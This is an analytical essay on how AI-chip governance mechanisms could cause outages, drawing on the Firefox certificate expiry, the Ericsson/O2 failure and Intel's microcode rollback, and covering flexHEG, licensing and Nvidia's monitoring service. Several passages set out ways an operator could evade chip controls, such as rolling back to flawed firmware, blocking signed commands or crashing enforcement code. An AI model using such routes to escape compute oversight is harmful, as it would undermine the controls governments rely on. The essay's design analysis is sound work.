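Firefox add-ons are small programs, mostly from outside developers, that block advertisements, manage tabs or otherwise extend the browser. In 2019 there were more than 15,000. According to Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019), malicious add-ons were a serious problem until 2015, when the company began to require a digital signature on each one. The requirement lets Mozilla enforce a minimum standard of review.

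A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder, and it is valid only between two dates. Mozilla uses three levels of certificates. The root certificate is built into Firefox, and Mozilla keeps its private key offline in a secure device. Every few years Mozilla uses that key to sign an intermediate certificate, whose key stays online for daily signing. For each add-on, the signing system creates a third certificate, signs it with the intermediate key and uses it to sign the add-on. Firefox checks an add-on by following this chain back to the root.

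Each add-on had its own certificate at the bottom of the chain, but nearly all of them shared one intermediate certificate. The intermediate certificate expired soon after midnight UTC on 4 May (Mozilla's accounts differ by about an hour on the time). Firefox could no longer complete the chain, so it disabled the add-ons, even though neither their code nor Firefox's had changed. The check failed closed for add-ons, while the browser kept running. Mooney estimates in *Add-ons Incident Retrospective Summary* that 40% to 50% of Firefox users had add-ons.

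### What the daily check delayed

Firefox checks signatures about once every 24 hours, at a time that varies from user to user, so some people lost their add-ons at once and others many hours later. To protect browsers that had not yet run the check, Mozilla sent them an instruction to postpone it. Mooney dates that instruction to about six hours after the certificate expired.

If browsers ran all day and their signature checks were evenly spaced, a quarter of those with add-ons would have lost them by then. Browsers looked for new instructions only every six hours, so this one would have taken another three hours to arrive, on average. About three-eighths of the browsers would therefore have lost their add-ons before the instruction reached them. Had Firefox checked signatures every hour, all of them would have lost their add-ons before Mozilla had anything to send.

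### A repair that left the add-ons alone

Mozilla decided against the obvious repair, signing every add-on again, because its signing system was too slow to handle 15,000 add-ons quickly and users would have had to manually update any that came from other websites. Its engineers worked on two alternatives at once, a new version of Firefox that would check certificates against a different date and a replacement certificate. They ended up using the replacement certificate.

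The replacement worked because Firefox tries any certificate it already has that might complete the chain, as well as those packed with the add-on. Mozilla gave the new intermediate certificate the same name and public key as the old one, so Firefox could use it to verify the same signatures. Once a browser received the new certificate, its existing add-ons became valid again.

Mozilla delivered it through Normandy, a system for sending research experiments, known as Studies, to users' browsers. These experiments are themselves add-ons, with unusually broad access to the browser. Mozilla built one that installed the new certificate and made Firefox immediately recheck every add-on. Mozilla signed this add-on under the new certificate so that Firefox would load it.

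Mozilla began sending the repair a little under nine hours after learning of the problem, and most users had it 6 to 12 hours later. Some of the delay came from sensible precautions. An engineer had to drive to the secure site where Mozilla kept the root key, and the first few attempts produced slightly wrong certificates, each of which took an hour or two to test. Mozilla had also turned off its signing system when the trouble began, so its engineers had to work around that to sign the repair.

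### Who could not receive it

Normandy reached only some of the affected browsers. Mozilla had tied Studies to Telemetry, its collection of usage data, so people who had turned off either one did not get the repair. Eric Rescorla, Firefox's chief technology officer, admitted that he had Studies turned off. Firefox for Android did not have Studies. The repair also failed on networks that inspect encrypted traffic, because Firefox's system for installing add-ons rejects intercepted connections. Normandy could not reach very old versions of Firefox.

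Mozilla had chosen Normandy for its speed. With Mozilla's other system for sending code between releases, browsers checked for updates only every 12 hours, according to the company's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019). Over the following weeks, Mozilla issued eight versions of a repair add-on and six new browser releases, partly because older versions of Firefox needed separate fixes and partly because some fixes had defects. The last came out on 24 May, 20 days after the expiry. Some users had turned on Telemetry just to get the repair, and to remove the unwanted data this produced, Mozilla deleted a week of data from all desktop users. Rescorla concluded that Mozilla needed a way to send updates even when everything else had failed.

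### Why knowing the date did not help

Mozilla had known the expiry date since it issued the certificate. Saint-Andre and Miller (2019), in *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report*, blame assumptions that Mozilla's teams had never compared. The team that ran the signing system knew the certificate was about to expire but believed that Firefox ignored the dates. This belief had some basis, because Mozilla had stopped Firefox from checking dates on the certificates at the bottom of the chain after an earlier outage. The team responsible for checking add-ons knew about that change, but may not have realised that a shared security library still checked the intermediate certificate. The testers did not know they needed to test what happened when a certificate expired.

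Mozilla had generated a replacement certificate in advance, presumably for signing new add-ons, but it had a different key and so could not have restored the old add-ons.

Saint-Andre and Miller also ask whether a signature should count as valid if the certificate was valid when Mozilla signed the add-on. Under that rule, add-ons would keep working after the certificate expired. But someone who stole the key could backdate the signature on a malicious add-on, unless an independent service recorded the time of every signature.

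Firefox's root certificate expired on 14 March 2025. This time Mozilla warned users, in *Root certificate will expire on 14 March* (2025), that they would lose their add-ons unless they updated to version 128 or a long-term support release. One user replied that several applications depended on version 51 and could not move quickly. Browsers that missed the deadline would also lose features that rely on remote updates, according to Mozilla's *Update Firefox to prevent add-ons issues from root certificate expiration*. Five days after the expiry, Mozilla reported that a bug was disabling some older add-ons even on updated browsers.

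### The same moment in many countries

Five months before the Firefox outage, an expired certificate disrupted mobile networks that used equipment from the Swedish company Ericsson. *O2 network outage* (2019), a decision by the British communications regulator Ofcom, reports that a certificate written into Ericsson's software expired at 4:30 a.m. on 6 December 2018. The software failed, and the disruption affected all 25 million direct customers of the operator O2 and lasted almost 23 hours. Finding a fix took about 12 hours. Within minutes of the British failure, SoftBank lost its 4G service across Japan. SoftBank's *Apology for Mobile Communication Service Troubles* (2018) reports that the software had been running for nine months and failed simultaneously at operators in 11 other countries. SoftBank restored service in about four and a half hours by returning to an older version. Ofcom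 judged O2's tests of new software to be robust, but the tests were not designed to find such a fault, and nobody had told O2 about the certificate.

Rolling out software gradually does not protect against a shared expiry date, because every device that has it fails at the same time. If an operator had installed Ericsson's software on one switch a week for nine months, the last switch would still have failed at the same moment as the first. Canary devices give no warning, because they reach the date when all the others do. The vendor also cannot stop the failure by withdrawing a file, as CrowdStrike withdrew its update after 78 minutes, because each machine's own clock triggers it.

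A test machine with its clock set forward can give early warning of an expiring certificate. Saint-Andre and Miller recommend this, and SoftBank made it a rule, according to the minutes of an accident review at Japan's communications ministry (総務省, *電気通信事故検証会議（第６回） 議事要旨*, 2019). A machine running 60 days ahead should fail 60 days before the others. The authority would need special test units for AI chips, because an ordinary chip's clock would have to resist changes by its operator.

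The review panel also heard a simpler suggestion, that Ericsson could have avoided the failure by choosing a longer validity period, since no outside body had issued the certificate and a short period was unnecessary. A longer period makes sense when expiry serves little purpose, but an authority relies on the expiry of an operating licence to withdraw permission.

### How many chips a signing outage would stop

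Suppose an authority gives each of a million AI chips a 90-day licence. If the expiry dates are spread evenly and each chip renews only on its last day, about 11,100 licences expire every day. A fault that prevents the authority from signing licences for one day would then stop about 1.1% of the chips.

If every licence had the same expiry date, perhaps because the authority introduced the scheme everywhere at once, a one-day outage would stop all million chips if it fell on that date and none otherwise. The average loss from an outage on a random day is 1.1% in both cases, but a shared date makes it possible for one short outage to stop the whole fleet.

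Even well-spread dates can disrupt a large training job. In a job with 100,000 chips split into 20 replicas of 5,000, if the chips' dates were mixed at random, a one-day outage would stop about 55 chips in each replica and so interrupt all 20. If the chips in each replica shared a date, and the replicas' dates were four and a half days apart, the outage would interrupt at most one replica, and about 78% of the time it would interrupt none.

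Early renewal helps more than spreading the expiry dates. If each chip has a 90-day licence, requests a new one on day 60 and keeps trying until it gets one, every chip has at least 30 days left when an outage begins. An outage shorter than 30 days then stops no chips, even if all the chips share an expiry date. *Atlas* (2026), a system for authenticating internet-connected devices, uses the same timetable, with 90-day certificates that devices start to renew 30 days before expiry. But someone has to notice that renewals are failing, or the chips will run normally for a month and then begin to shut down.

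Some designs would lose this protection in a power cut. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small circuits in each chip, each with an allowance of computation that a licence tops up. The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a chip that restarted during a signing outage would stay off, even if it had renewed the day before. In the earlier design from *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024), a power cut also cancels the rest of a partly used licence, but the paper suggests that a chip could store several licences and use the next one when it restarts.

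Renewing the add-ons' own certificates early would not have kept them working either, because the certificate that expired was one level above those. Chips with staggered licences would also all stop together if they checked the date on a single certificate behind those licences and it expired. Petrie recommends using different keys for different batches of chips, to limit the damage if someone steals a key. If the certificates for those keys also expired at different times, a missed renewal would stop only one batch.

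### The price of a longer margin

A chip cannot detect whether an authority is unable to sign its licence or has refused to, so any margin for outages also helps a user whose permission the authority has withdrawn. If chips renew on the last day, that user has between 0 and 90 days left, or 45 on average. If they renew on day 60, the range is 30 to 90 days, or 60 on average. An owner could also save up spare licences and keep running chips after approvals stopped. Petrie suggests that, before issuing more licences, regulators ask for attestation that a chip has used its old ones.

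An authority could try to cancel a licence before it expires, but experience with websites is discouraging. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) examines certificates that remain valid after the owner of a web address has let it lapse, and finds that 96% are never revoked. This may be because nobody takes the trouble, whereas an AI authority would have a strong reason to act. But the authority would still have to get the cancellation to the chip, and Petrie points out that this can't be done reliably if the chip is shielded and offline.

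Shorter licences can keep the same margin and leave a revoked user less time, but they must be renewed more often. The table assumes that chips' renewal dates are evenly spread. Its 90-day rows are close to the three-month interval that flexHEG's designers use as an example.

| Length of licence | Chip renews on | Outage that chips can survive | Time left to a revoked user | Renewals a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
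| 90 days | Last day | None | 45 days on average, 90 at most | 4 |
| 90 days | Day 60 | Up to 30 days | 60 days on average, 90 at most | 6 |
| 40 days | Day 10 | Up to 30 days | 35 days on average, 40 at most | 37 |
| 7 days | Day 1 | Up to 6 days | 6.5 days on average, 7 at most | 365 |

Petrie favours licences that last long enough, perhaps days, for the authority to restore communication by another route, such as a satellite link or a storage device carried to the data centre. The 2018 and 2019 outages somewhat support a margin of that length. O2 was back to normal in under 23 hours, and most Firefox users had the repair within about 21. But Mozilla needed 20 days to finish its repairs for older versions, so a six-day margin might still be too short for data centres with old or unusual chips.

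## Intel's withdrawn microcode of 2018 and the limits of rollback

In January 2018, after a security fix for its processors made some computers restart without warning, Intel recommended going back to an earlier version. SoftBank ended its outage that December the same way, by returning to an older version of Ericsson's software. Rolling back is often the quickest way to recover from a bad update, so an authority governing AI chips would want to be able to do it. The authority would also want downgrade protection, which conflicts with rollback because it stops a device from running old versions with known flaws.

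### Two weeks to withdraw a fix

In early January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that could let a program read passwords and other data in protected memory. Intel's defence against one form of Spectre (variant 2) needed new microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. Intel released it on 8 January.

Three days later Intel reported that a few customers were seeing more restarts than usual. The notice, quoted by bit-tech, named two older processor designs, Broadwell and Haswell, in personal computers and data centres. At first Intel still advised customers to install the fix. On 22 January it announced that it had found the cause and asked computer makers, cloud companies, software vendors and users to stop deploying the new microcode, according to the transcript at TechPowerUp. Intel wanted device makers and operating system vendors to return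 to the previous year's version, Nestor (2018) reports in *Intel Identifies Cause of Reboot Issue, Asks the Industry to Use*.

Intel took 14 days to withdraw its update, while CrowdStrike took 78 minutes. The kind of fault probably explains much of the difference. CrowdStrike's file crashed almost every machine that used it, usually within moments. Intel's microcode made restarts more frequent, but computers restart unexpectedly for many other reasons, so the pattern became clear only when customers compared many machines over several days.

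### Where a computer keeps its microcode

Microcode controls how a processor carries out a program's more complicated instructions. Each processor leaves the factory with a permanent version. Corrections go into a small memory that is erased when the power goes off, so the computer must reload them at every start. The start-up firmware usually loads them from a flash chip on the motherboard, and the operating system can then load a newer version from disk.

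If a bad copy of the microcode came with the operating system, an administrator can delete the file and restart, which removes the bad version completely. If it came with the firmware, restarting loads it again. The operating system normally can't replace it with an older copy, because it loads its own copy only if that copy is newer, so the owner has to wait for new firmware from the computer's maker. Intel had already sent its partners an early version of the corrected microcode by 22 January, but MCPmag (2018) pointed out that users would get the fix only as fast as computer makers could test it.

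AI accelerators could load all their changeable firmware in the same temporary way. *Flashless/Streaming Boot using OCP, PCIe, and DMTF Standards* (Sampath, 2024) describes how a controller in a server could send each device its firmware at every start, so the device needs no flash chip. Flash wears out, takes far longer to write than to read, and often can't be replaced on site. To withdraw a version, an operator would replace the controller's copy and switch the devices off and on again.

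This arrangement would slow startup and make several devices depend on one controller, so none of them could start if it failed. Sampath estimates that the first 200 kilobytes would take about four seconds to load over a typical slow connection. The operator could also choose which firmware a governed chip received each time it started. A signature would limit the choice to genuine versions, but these would include old ones with known flaws, so the chip would still need its own record of the oldest version it may run.

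### Microsoft's off switch

A few days after Intel's request, Microsoft released an update for computers that already had the bad microcode in their firmware. The update left the microcode in place and stopped Windows from using the defence that depended on it. Microsoft's *Update to disable mitigation against Spectre, Variant 2* says that in the company's tests this prevented the restarts, which could cause "data loss or corruption". Customers had to download the update themselves, but advanced users could instead turn the defence off and on with a registry setting.

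The drawback was that these computers lost their protection against variant 2. Microsoft noted that nobody had reported an attack using variant 2 as of 25 January, and advised customers to restore the defence once Intel had solved the problem. Microsoft's *Update to enable mitigation against Spectre, Variant 2* describes a companion update that turned the defence on, but first tells customers to check what Intel and their computer's maker recommended.

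Microsoft's remedy worked because Windows was separate from the microcode and could run without the new feature. Governance code could be built the same way if the part that starts the chip could turn off a single rule even when that rule's code had failed. But unlike Microsoft, the authority could not let users control the switch, and would have to require a signed instruction to operate it. It would also have less time to restore the rule than Microsoft had to restore its feature, because every operator would know at once that nobody was enforcing the rule.

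### Two slots and a recovery image

Many devices prepare for bad firmware by having two slots, each large enough for a complete version. Suppose a chip runs version 7 from slot A. It writes version 8 to slot B while still running, marks it as on trial and restarts from it. If version 8 passes a health check, the chip accepts it. If version 8 crashes before passing, the bootloader counts the failed attempts and, after perhaps three, starts version 7 from slot A. If version 8 freezes, it stops resetting a watchdog timer, which then restarts the chip.

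No technician has to visit the machine, whereas the CrowdStrike crash required manual repairs. But the trial catches only faults that appear before it ends. A computer with Intel's microcode could have started normally, passed the check and restarted unexpectedly three days later. The old version should therefore stay in its slot well after the chip has accepted the new one. Some devices can copy firmware between slots automatically, and NVIDIA's manual for one of its network switches lists a command to set "automatic background copy". If such a copy replaces version 7 with a second copy of version 8, it protects against damaged storage but leaves no earlier version to restore if version 8 is faulty.

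Rolling back the code also doesn't fix a bad policy that the chip stores separately. In the earlier example of a program with room for eight regions, version 7 would probably have had the same bug as version 8, and it would have read the same list of nine regions. The chip needs a second slot for its policy and must count crashes against the newest policy as well as the newest code.

The 2017 draft of NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, which the agency published in final form as SP 800-193 in May 2018, covers both code and data. It groups its advice under three headings:

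- **Protection:** the device accepts only authorised changes to its firmware and to critical data, which includes policies.
- **Detection:** it checks signatures or cryptographic fingerprints before using them, and may use a watchdog timer as well.
- **Recovery:** it restores a good copy from a place that a fault or attack on the running firmware cannot reach.

A good copy of the firmware is called a recovery image. A device can store it locally or fetch it over a network, and NIST recommends supporting both. To recover data, the draft suggests trying the last copy that worked, then an earlier one, then a remote copy and finally the factory settings. It also forbids a device from relying on its own stored policies to recover those policies, since they may be damaged. An AI chip that looked up the recovery server's address in its policy file would break this rule.

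NIST designed the scheme mainly against attackers, so its detection methods are weaker against honest mistakes. A faulty official update can pass these methods and the format check that the draft recommends for new data, just as the July file passed CrowdStrike's own checks. The watchdog timer is the only method NIST lists that responds to how the firmware behaves.

### Why a chip refuses old versions

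Old firmware keeps its valid signature after somebody finds a flaw in the firmware. Without further protection, an attacker could install the old version, which the device would accept as genuine, and exploit the flaw. An operator could do the same to escape a rule on an AI chip. Petrie and Aarne describe the standard defence, in which the device compares the firmware's version number with a value in secure memory.

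CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* describes how Caliptra, an open design for the security component of a larger chip, prevents rollback. The chip records the minimum firmware version it will accept in fuses, which can change from 0 to 1 but never back. Caliptra burns one more fuse each time the minimum rises by one, because ordinary binary counting would sometimes require turning 1s back into 0s, as in going from 7 (0111) to 8 (1000). Only code in permanent memory can burn the fuses, on the instruction of signed firmware, and it does so before any changeable firmware runs.

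The restriction matters because the counter can itself be used to disable a chip. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, explains that an attacker able to change the counter could lower it to bring back old flaws or raise it to block every future update. The manufacturer can also block updates by accident. CHIPS Alliance warns that a release that raises the minimum by mistake "cannot be undone".

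Downgrade protection thus removes the remedy Intel asked for in 2018. If a chip raises its minimum version to 8 as soon as it installs version 8, and version 8 turns out to be faulty, the chip will not start version 7, even if a good copy is still in the other slot. NIST's draft acknowledges the conflict and says devices should block only unauthorised returns to an older version. One way it suggests to authorise a return is for someone at the machine to approve it, perhaps by pressing a button, though it adds that a rogue administrator could abuse this. With governed AI chips, the people at the machine work for the operator, so this method would be safe only if an inspector also had to be present.

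Nvidia's data-centre products already have elements of both. The same switch manual has a command that displays the minimum security version, and the *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* includes a procedure for forcing a downgrade.

### From version 7 to version 10

The usual way to reconcile the two is to keep the minimum allowed version below the running version. In CHIPS Alliance's example, a device runs version 10 with a minimum of 7, so it can return to versions 7, 8 or 9. The table shows what happens to a chip whose version 7 has a flaw that lets operators evade a rule. Version 8 fixes the flaw but has a different fault, which appears only after the authority has raised the minimum.

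| Step | Version running | Minimum | Can the chip run version 7's code? | Can an operator use the old flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 7 | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| Install version 8 | 8 | 7 | Yes, from the other slot | Yes, by reinstalling version 7 |
| Raise the minimum after a bake time | 8 | 8 | No | No |
| Discover the fault, and sign version 7's code again as version 9 | 9 | 8 | Yes, under the new number | Yes |
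| Install version 10, which corrects both problems, and raise the minimum after another bake time | 10 | 10 | No | No |

MITRE's *Firmware Rollback Protections* describes both the delayed increase and the renumbering of old firmware. Renumbering works because the chip checks only the version number, not the age of the code. But it also brings back the flaw on every chip that installs version 9, and the authority can't exclude that version until it has a replacement ready and raises the minimum to 10. If version 8 combined the security fix with other changes, and one of the other changes caused the problem, version 9 could be the old code plus the fix. Releasing security fixes separately from new features would make this much easier.

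### What the bake time costs

During the bake time, an operator can roll back to version 7 and exploit its flaw. Attestation would reveal the rollback but not prevent it. A shorter bake time leaves less time for this but raises the chance of locking in a faulty update.

Detecting a fault like Intel's requires a fairly long wait. Suppose version 8 gives each chip a 1% chance of an unexpected restart on any day, and the authority watches 100 chips. In the first hour it would expect 0.04 restarts, so it would almost certainly see none. The chance of seeing at least one reaches 63% after a day and 95% after three days. The authority must also distinguish these restarts from ordinary failures. Salpekar and colleagues' figure of one failure every 18 minutes among 100,000 GPUs is equivalent to 0.08% of chips a day, or about a quarter of a failure among 100 chips in three days. The fault would cause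 three restarts on average in that time, which is a noticeable difference but hardly a conclusive one. With 1,000 chips, the authority would expect 30 restarts from the fault and about two ordinary failures.

Either the chip or the authority could also determine when the bake time has ended. Ban's *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot* describes a design from the chip company Arm in which a device that can revert raises its counter only after a test run and a health check, possibly with a second restart. This needs no outside message, but it takes account only of what happened to that one device during the test. Alternatively, the authority could send a signed command after seeing results from many chips, though MITRE points out that somebody could block it. If the device waits for the command before starting work, a blocked message or a network failure keeps it idle. If it starts work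 anyway, an AI chip's operator could block the command and keep version 7 available permanently.

Some designs allow no bake time for part of their firmware. Although CHIPS Alliance describes the minimum and current security numbers as independent, Caliptra raises the minimum for its own core firmware as soon as it has verified a version with a higher number. The manufacturer can still keep rollback possible by giving the new release the same security number as the old one. For this reason, Ban recommends keeping a security counter separate from the ordinary version number and increasing it only when a release fixes a security flaw. A release that only adds a feature then remains fully reversible.

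### What the repair costs

Version 9 reuses version 7's code, but releasing it still takes time. Version 8 may have changed the format of the chip's stored data, and NIST's draft says that new firmware should be able to read such data, convert it or at least reset it to the default values. Version 7's code was written before any such change, so the authority has to test it on chips that have run version 8. If several states must sign each update, as Petrie and Aarne suggest, collecting the signatures could take longer than the tests. The chips must then download the new version, and those that crash at start-up can do so only if they have a working recovery program.

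The authority could save time by signing version 9 before releasing version 8 and keeping version 9 locked away. But anyone who obtained a copy could use it to restore the old flaw on any chip until the authority raised the minimum version above 9.

Every increase also uses up fuses. A counter with 32 usable positions would last eight years at one increase a quarter. Microchip documents a 256-bit counter, which would outlast any accelerator, but CHIPS Alliance's sample configuration gives each component only eight positions, enough for two years of quarterly increases. A chip with that counter could not complete the example in the table because its minimum could never go above 8. Under Caliptra's rules, it would reject any component with a higher number, including version 9. The authority could number the repair 8 instead, but then it could never exclude the old flaw by raising the minimum.

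The authority could use operating licences to set a minimum version that it can later lower. It would renew licences only for chips whose attestation showed version 8 or later. If version 8 proved faulty, it could accept version 7 again, because it would not have burned any fuses. The rule would take effect more slowly than burning a fuse, since chips running version 7 could continue until their existing licences expired. It would also fail if the flaw in version 7 let an operator skip the licence check or falsify the attestation. In those cases, the authority would have to burn the fuse, which it could not reverse.

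## Update and licensing schemes for AI accelerators

Data-centre operators already use monitoring software from Nvidia on more than 100,000 GPUs, and by early December 2026 the US Congress was close to requiring location checks on exported AI chips. Schemes that could stop a chip from running are still only designs. A bad update to one of these schemes would do the most harm, because its code would have the most control over the chip.

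### Nvidia's monitoring software

Fleet Intelligence is a free Nvidia service that shows operators how their GPUs are performing. The operator installs a program called an agent on each server, and the agent sends readings such as temperature, power use and errors to Nvidia's cloud. When Nvidia first announced the service, the company described it as optional and said that Nvidia GPUs had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

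Nvidia will soon require neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out GPUs for AI) outside the US to use the service to help prevent smuggling. It announced the requirement on 30 November 2026, Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify before Congress that week (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). An executive at a company that supplies Nvidia servers in Malaysia told Martin that the company would adopt the service if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs.

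In its launch post, Nvidia calls the agent "read-only" and says it will not change the server's configuration. Nvidia (2026) also promises "no system modifications" in the description published with the source code. These statements describe what the agent is meant to do, but they don't rule out a server crash, because software can crash a machine even when it is only trying to read a value, as CrowdStrike's Content Interpreter did on Windows.

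The agent is safer mainly because it runs outside the kernel. According to Nvidia's *Architecture*, it runs as a process on the server or inside a container (a package that isolates a program) with access to some of the server's files and devices. It probably has administrator rights. Nvidia's *Usage* tells operators to use those rights when querying the agent, because only the account that owns the agent's local connection can open it. A program with such rights could damage the server by deleting the wrong file, but if it only crashed, the server would normally keep running.

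The agent could still bring down a server indirectly. It gets its GPU readings through Nvidia's driver, part of which runs in the kernel, so a new kind of query could trigger an existing bug there. The agent could also use up the server's memory, though Nvidia's *Configuration* lists a setting that limits how much it takes. The agent should need less than 500 megabytes according to *Usage*, or less than 100 according to the description from April 2026.

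Such a fault would probably not reach every operator at once. Nvidia's *DEB Installation* tells operators to download and install each new version themselves, and its *Helm Installation* has those using Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, choose the version. An operator can therefore try a new version on ten servers before installing it on the rest. Nvidia's new requirement could weaken this protection. If Nvidia set a deadline for installing a particular version, many operators might do so in the same few days.

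Operators can also stop the agent, turn off its integrity checks or disconnect it from Nvidia's service. That makes a faulty version easy to remove, but also makes the agent easy to evade. Nvidia would see only that the reports had stopped, which a network fault could also cause.

### A mistake on Nvidia's own servers

An error in the cloud service could affect the whole fleet without anyone installing anything. Once a day, by default, the agent collects firmware measurements that each GPU has signed. An Nvidia service compares them with reference values from when Nvidia built the firmware and returns a pass or fail.

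Suppose Nvidia published a wrong reference value for a firmware version running on 60,000 GPUs that are checked daily. Within a day, all 60,000 would fail the check and look as if someone had tampered with them, though they would keep working. An export official who saw only one company's results might suspect smuggling. Officials should therefore compare results across companies before they penalise anyone for a failed check, because failures at many companies would suggest that Nvidia had made a mistake.

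The integrity checks work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and newer GPUs, so the many older Hopper chips can report their condition but cannot prove that their firmware is genuine. Passing the checks also doesn't show where a GPU is. Operators can enter a server's location when they enrol it, but a smuggler could enter a false one. Nvidia would need other evidence, such as the network address a report came from. Nvidia says it will also continue to inspect customers' sites.

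### Location checks under the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require checks on exported AI chips. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 allows mechanisms in software, firmware or hardware, as well as physical ones such as periodic audits at the customer's site (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). The Commerce Department would choose which to require. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and location signals based on pings, which are timed challenges that show how far a chip is from a server.

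These options carry very different outage risks. Counting chips during an inspection can't crash them, but pings require code to answer the challenges, and that code could have a bug. Inspections are easier to cheat, though. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that "periodic" does not guarantee surprise visits, and that a company with advance notice could move incriminating items before the inspectors arrived.

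The passage Rehman quotes requires a mechanism that enables "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. A mechanism could meet that requirement without being able to turn the chip off. If the servers that send the pings broke down, a chip with this mechanism would keep working, but its location record would have a gap.

Petrie and colleagues describe a stricter use of the same technique, in which a chip stops if it cannot verify that it is close to a trusted landmark. The failure of one landmark could then stop every chip that relied on it. If a chip could use any of three landmarks, each out of service 1% of the time, all three would be down together one-millionth of the time, assuming they failed independently. But they could fail together if the authority sent all three the same faulty update.

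The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could do it. According to Newsroom America, they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

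Even if Foster is right that the requirements are feasible, they may be untested, which matters more for outages. CrowdStrike's sensor was feasible too, but it failed on a pattern that nobody had tested. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and should use techniques already feasible at enactment. That might favour a program like Fleet Intelligence over new firmware. The program would be a fairly safe choice because operators can install it gradually and remove it if it fails.

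In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the bill and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The Chinese government called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), this was the last approval they needed to join the defence bill. Congress was expected to release the text within days. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three measures, said that any chip leaving the US should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

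### Who could change the rules in flexHEG

FlexHEG's guarantee processor could stop a chip for breaking a rule or missing an update. Petrie and colleagues leave open who would set the rules. It could be anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. Petrie and Aarne add that an update could change the conditions for accepting later updates.

That power would let governments add a new member or replace a stolen key, but a mistake in using it could be permanent. Suppose a chip accepts an update if four of six states have signed it. The states then send out a file with a new list of keys, which mistakenly contains only three keys but still requires four signatures. The chip accepts the file because it has four valid signatures under the old rules. From then on, no update can have enough valid signatures, including one that would correct the list. If chips must install a new update every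 three months to keep running, every chip that installed the file would stop within three months.

A chip could guard against this by keeping its old signing rules until it received a test message that satisfied the new ones. In the example, the states could not have produced that message, so the chip would have kept the old rules and could still have been corrected.

Petrie and colleagues would also let the authority lengthen or shorten the update deadline. A longer deadline would help if the authority had to pause a faulty release. But each chip would have to receive and accept the extension, so it might not help chips whose update software had already failed.

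### How rare a false alarm must be

Petrie and Aarne list 25 design goals for flexHEG. Two of them are that the device should rarely detect tampering or a broken rule by mistake, and that it should not make the accelerator much less reliable. They suggest allowing regular maintenance or arranging chips so that a system can tolerate some failures.

In a large training job, even one false alarm per chip every ten years would be too many. At that rate, false alarms would stop a job on 100,000 chips about 27 times a day. Such a job already has about 80 failures a day at the rate Salpekar and colleagues reported, so false alarms would add about a third to that number. To keep the increase to 1% or less, false alarms would have to occur no more than about once every 340 years per chip.

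Petrie and colleagues mention that one guarantee processor could manage several AI chips in a shared enclosure. If each processor managed eight chips and had a false alarm once every ten years, a job with 100,000 chips would have about three stoppages a day instead of the 27 it would have with one processor per chip. Each stoppage would affect eight chips rather than one, but a job that needs every chip would stop either way. Sharing would not help with a faulty update, because every processor would receive it.

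The guarantee processor would ideally use an open-source, standardised design. Anyone could then inspect the code, and an outsider might notice a mismatch like the one between CrowdStrike's 21 fields and 20 values before it caused a crash. But an unnoticed bug would affect every manufacturer's chips, whereas Cloudflare's use of two separately written proxies limited the damage from bugs in either one. FlexHEG lacks that protection because governments that distrust one another need code they can all examine.

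### Work that no update could forbid

Petrie and colleagues' appendix on governance mechanisms includes what they call baseline rulesets. One is a maximum cluster size, as a minimal rule for small-scale uses. Another is a set of "irrevocably allowed workloads", which a chip would always be able to run.

A baseline could limit the damage from a bad policy as well as from an authority that abused its power. Suppose a chip's permanent rules let it work in groups of up to 64 chips. If a new policy mistakenly set the maximum group size to zero, large training jobs would stop, but a hospital running a diagnostic model on eight would be unaffected.

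If the main program both read new policies and applied the baseline, a malformed policy could crash it and stop even the work the baseline permits. The baseline would therefore need its own small piece of code, which never read the policy file and could let small groups run after the main program crashed. An operator could then crash the main program deliberately, but would gain only what the baseline already allowed.

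### Keeping the self-destruct mechanism off the network

If flexHEG's enclosure detected tampering, it would erase the secret keys, including the one the chip uses to sign claims about its work. It could also be set to permanently disable the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses on it. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism entirely separate from the guarantee processor "to ensure there is no way to remotely trigger" it.

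Because of this separation, a faulty update could stop chips but should not destroy them. If chips rented for $3 an hour, the owners of a million idle chips would lose $72 million a day in rental income. Replacing a million chips at $30,000 each would cost $30 billion, more than five times Parametrix's estimate of the Fortune 500's losses from the CrowdStrike outage. Manufacturers would also need months or years to make that many.

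An update might still set off the mechanism indirectly. For instance, if the enclosure treated unusual heat as a sign of attack, firmware that made the chip run too hot could cause a false alarm. Even if no fuses blew, the chip would lose the key that proved its identity, so it might be unable to get a licence until somebody supplied a new one.

Some agreements could work without a destructive response to tampering. Petrie and Aarne say that an enclosure that shows signs of tampering is enough if the aim is only to verify past work. They want the destructive response for promises about future work, which an owner could otherwise break by removing the control. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspections do, rather than make it impossible. Ansari's standard is much safer with respect to outages, because a false alarm would lead to an inspection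 and leave the chip intact.

### Where the guarantee processor would sit

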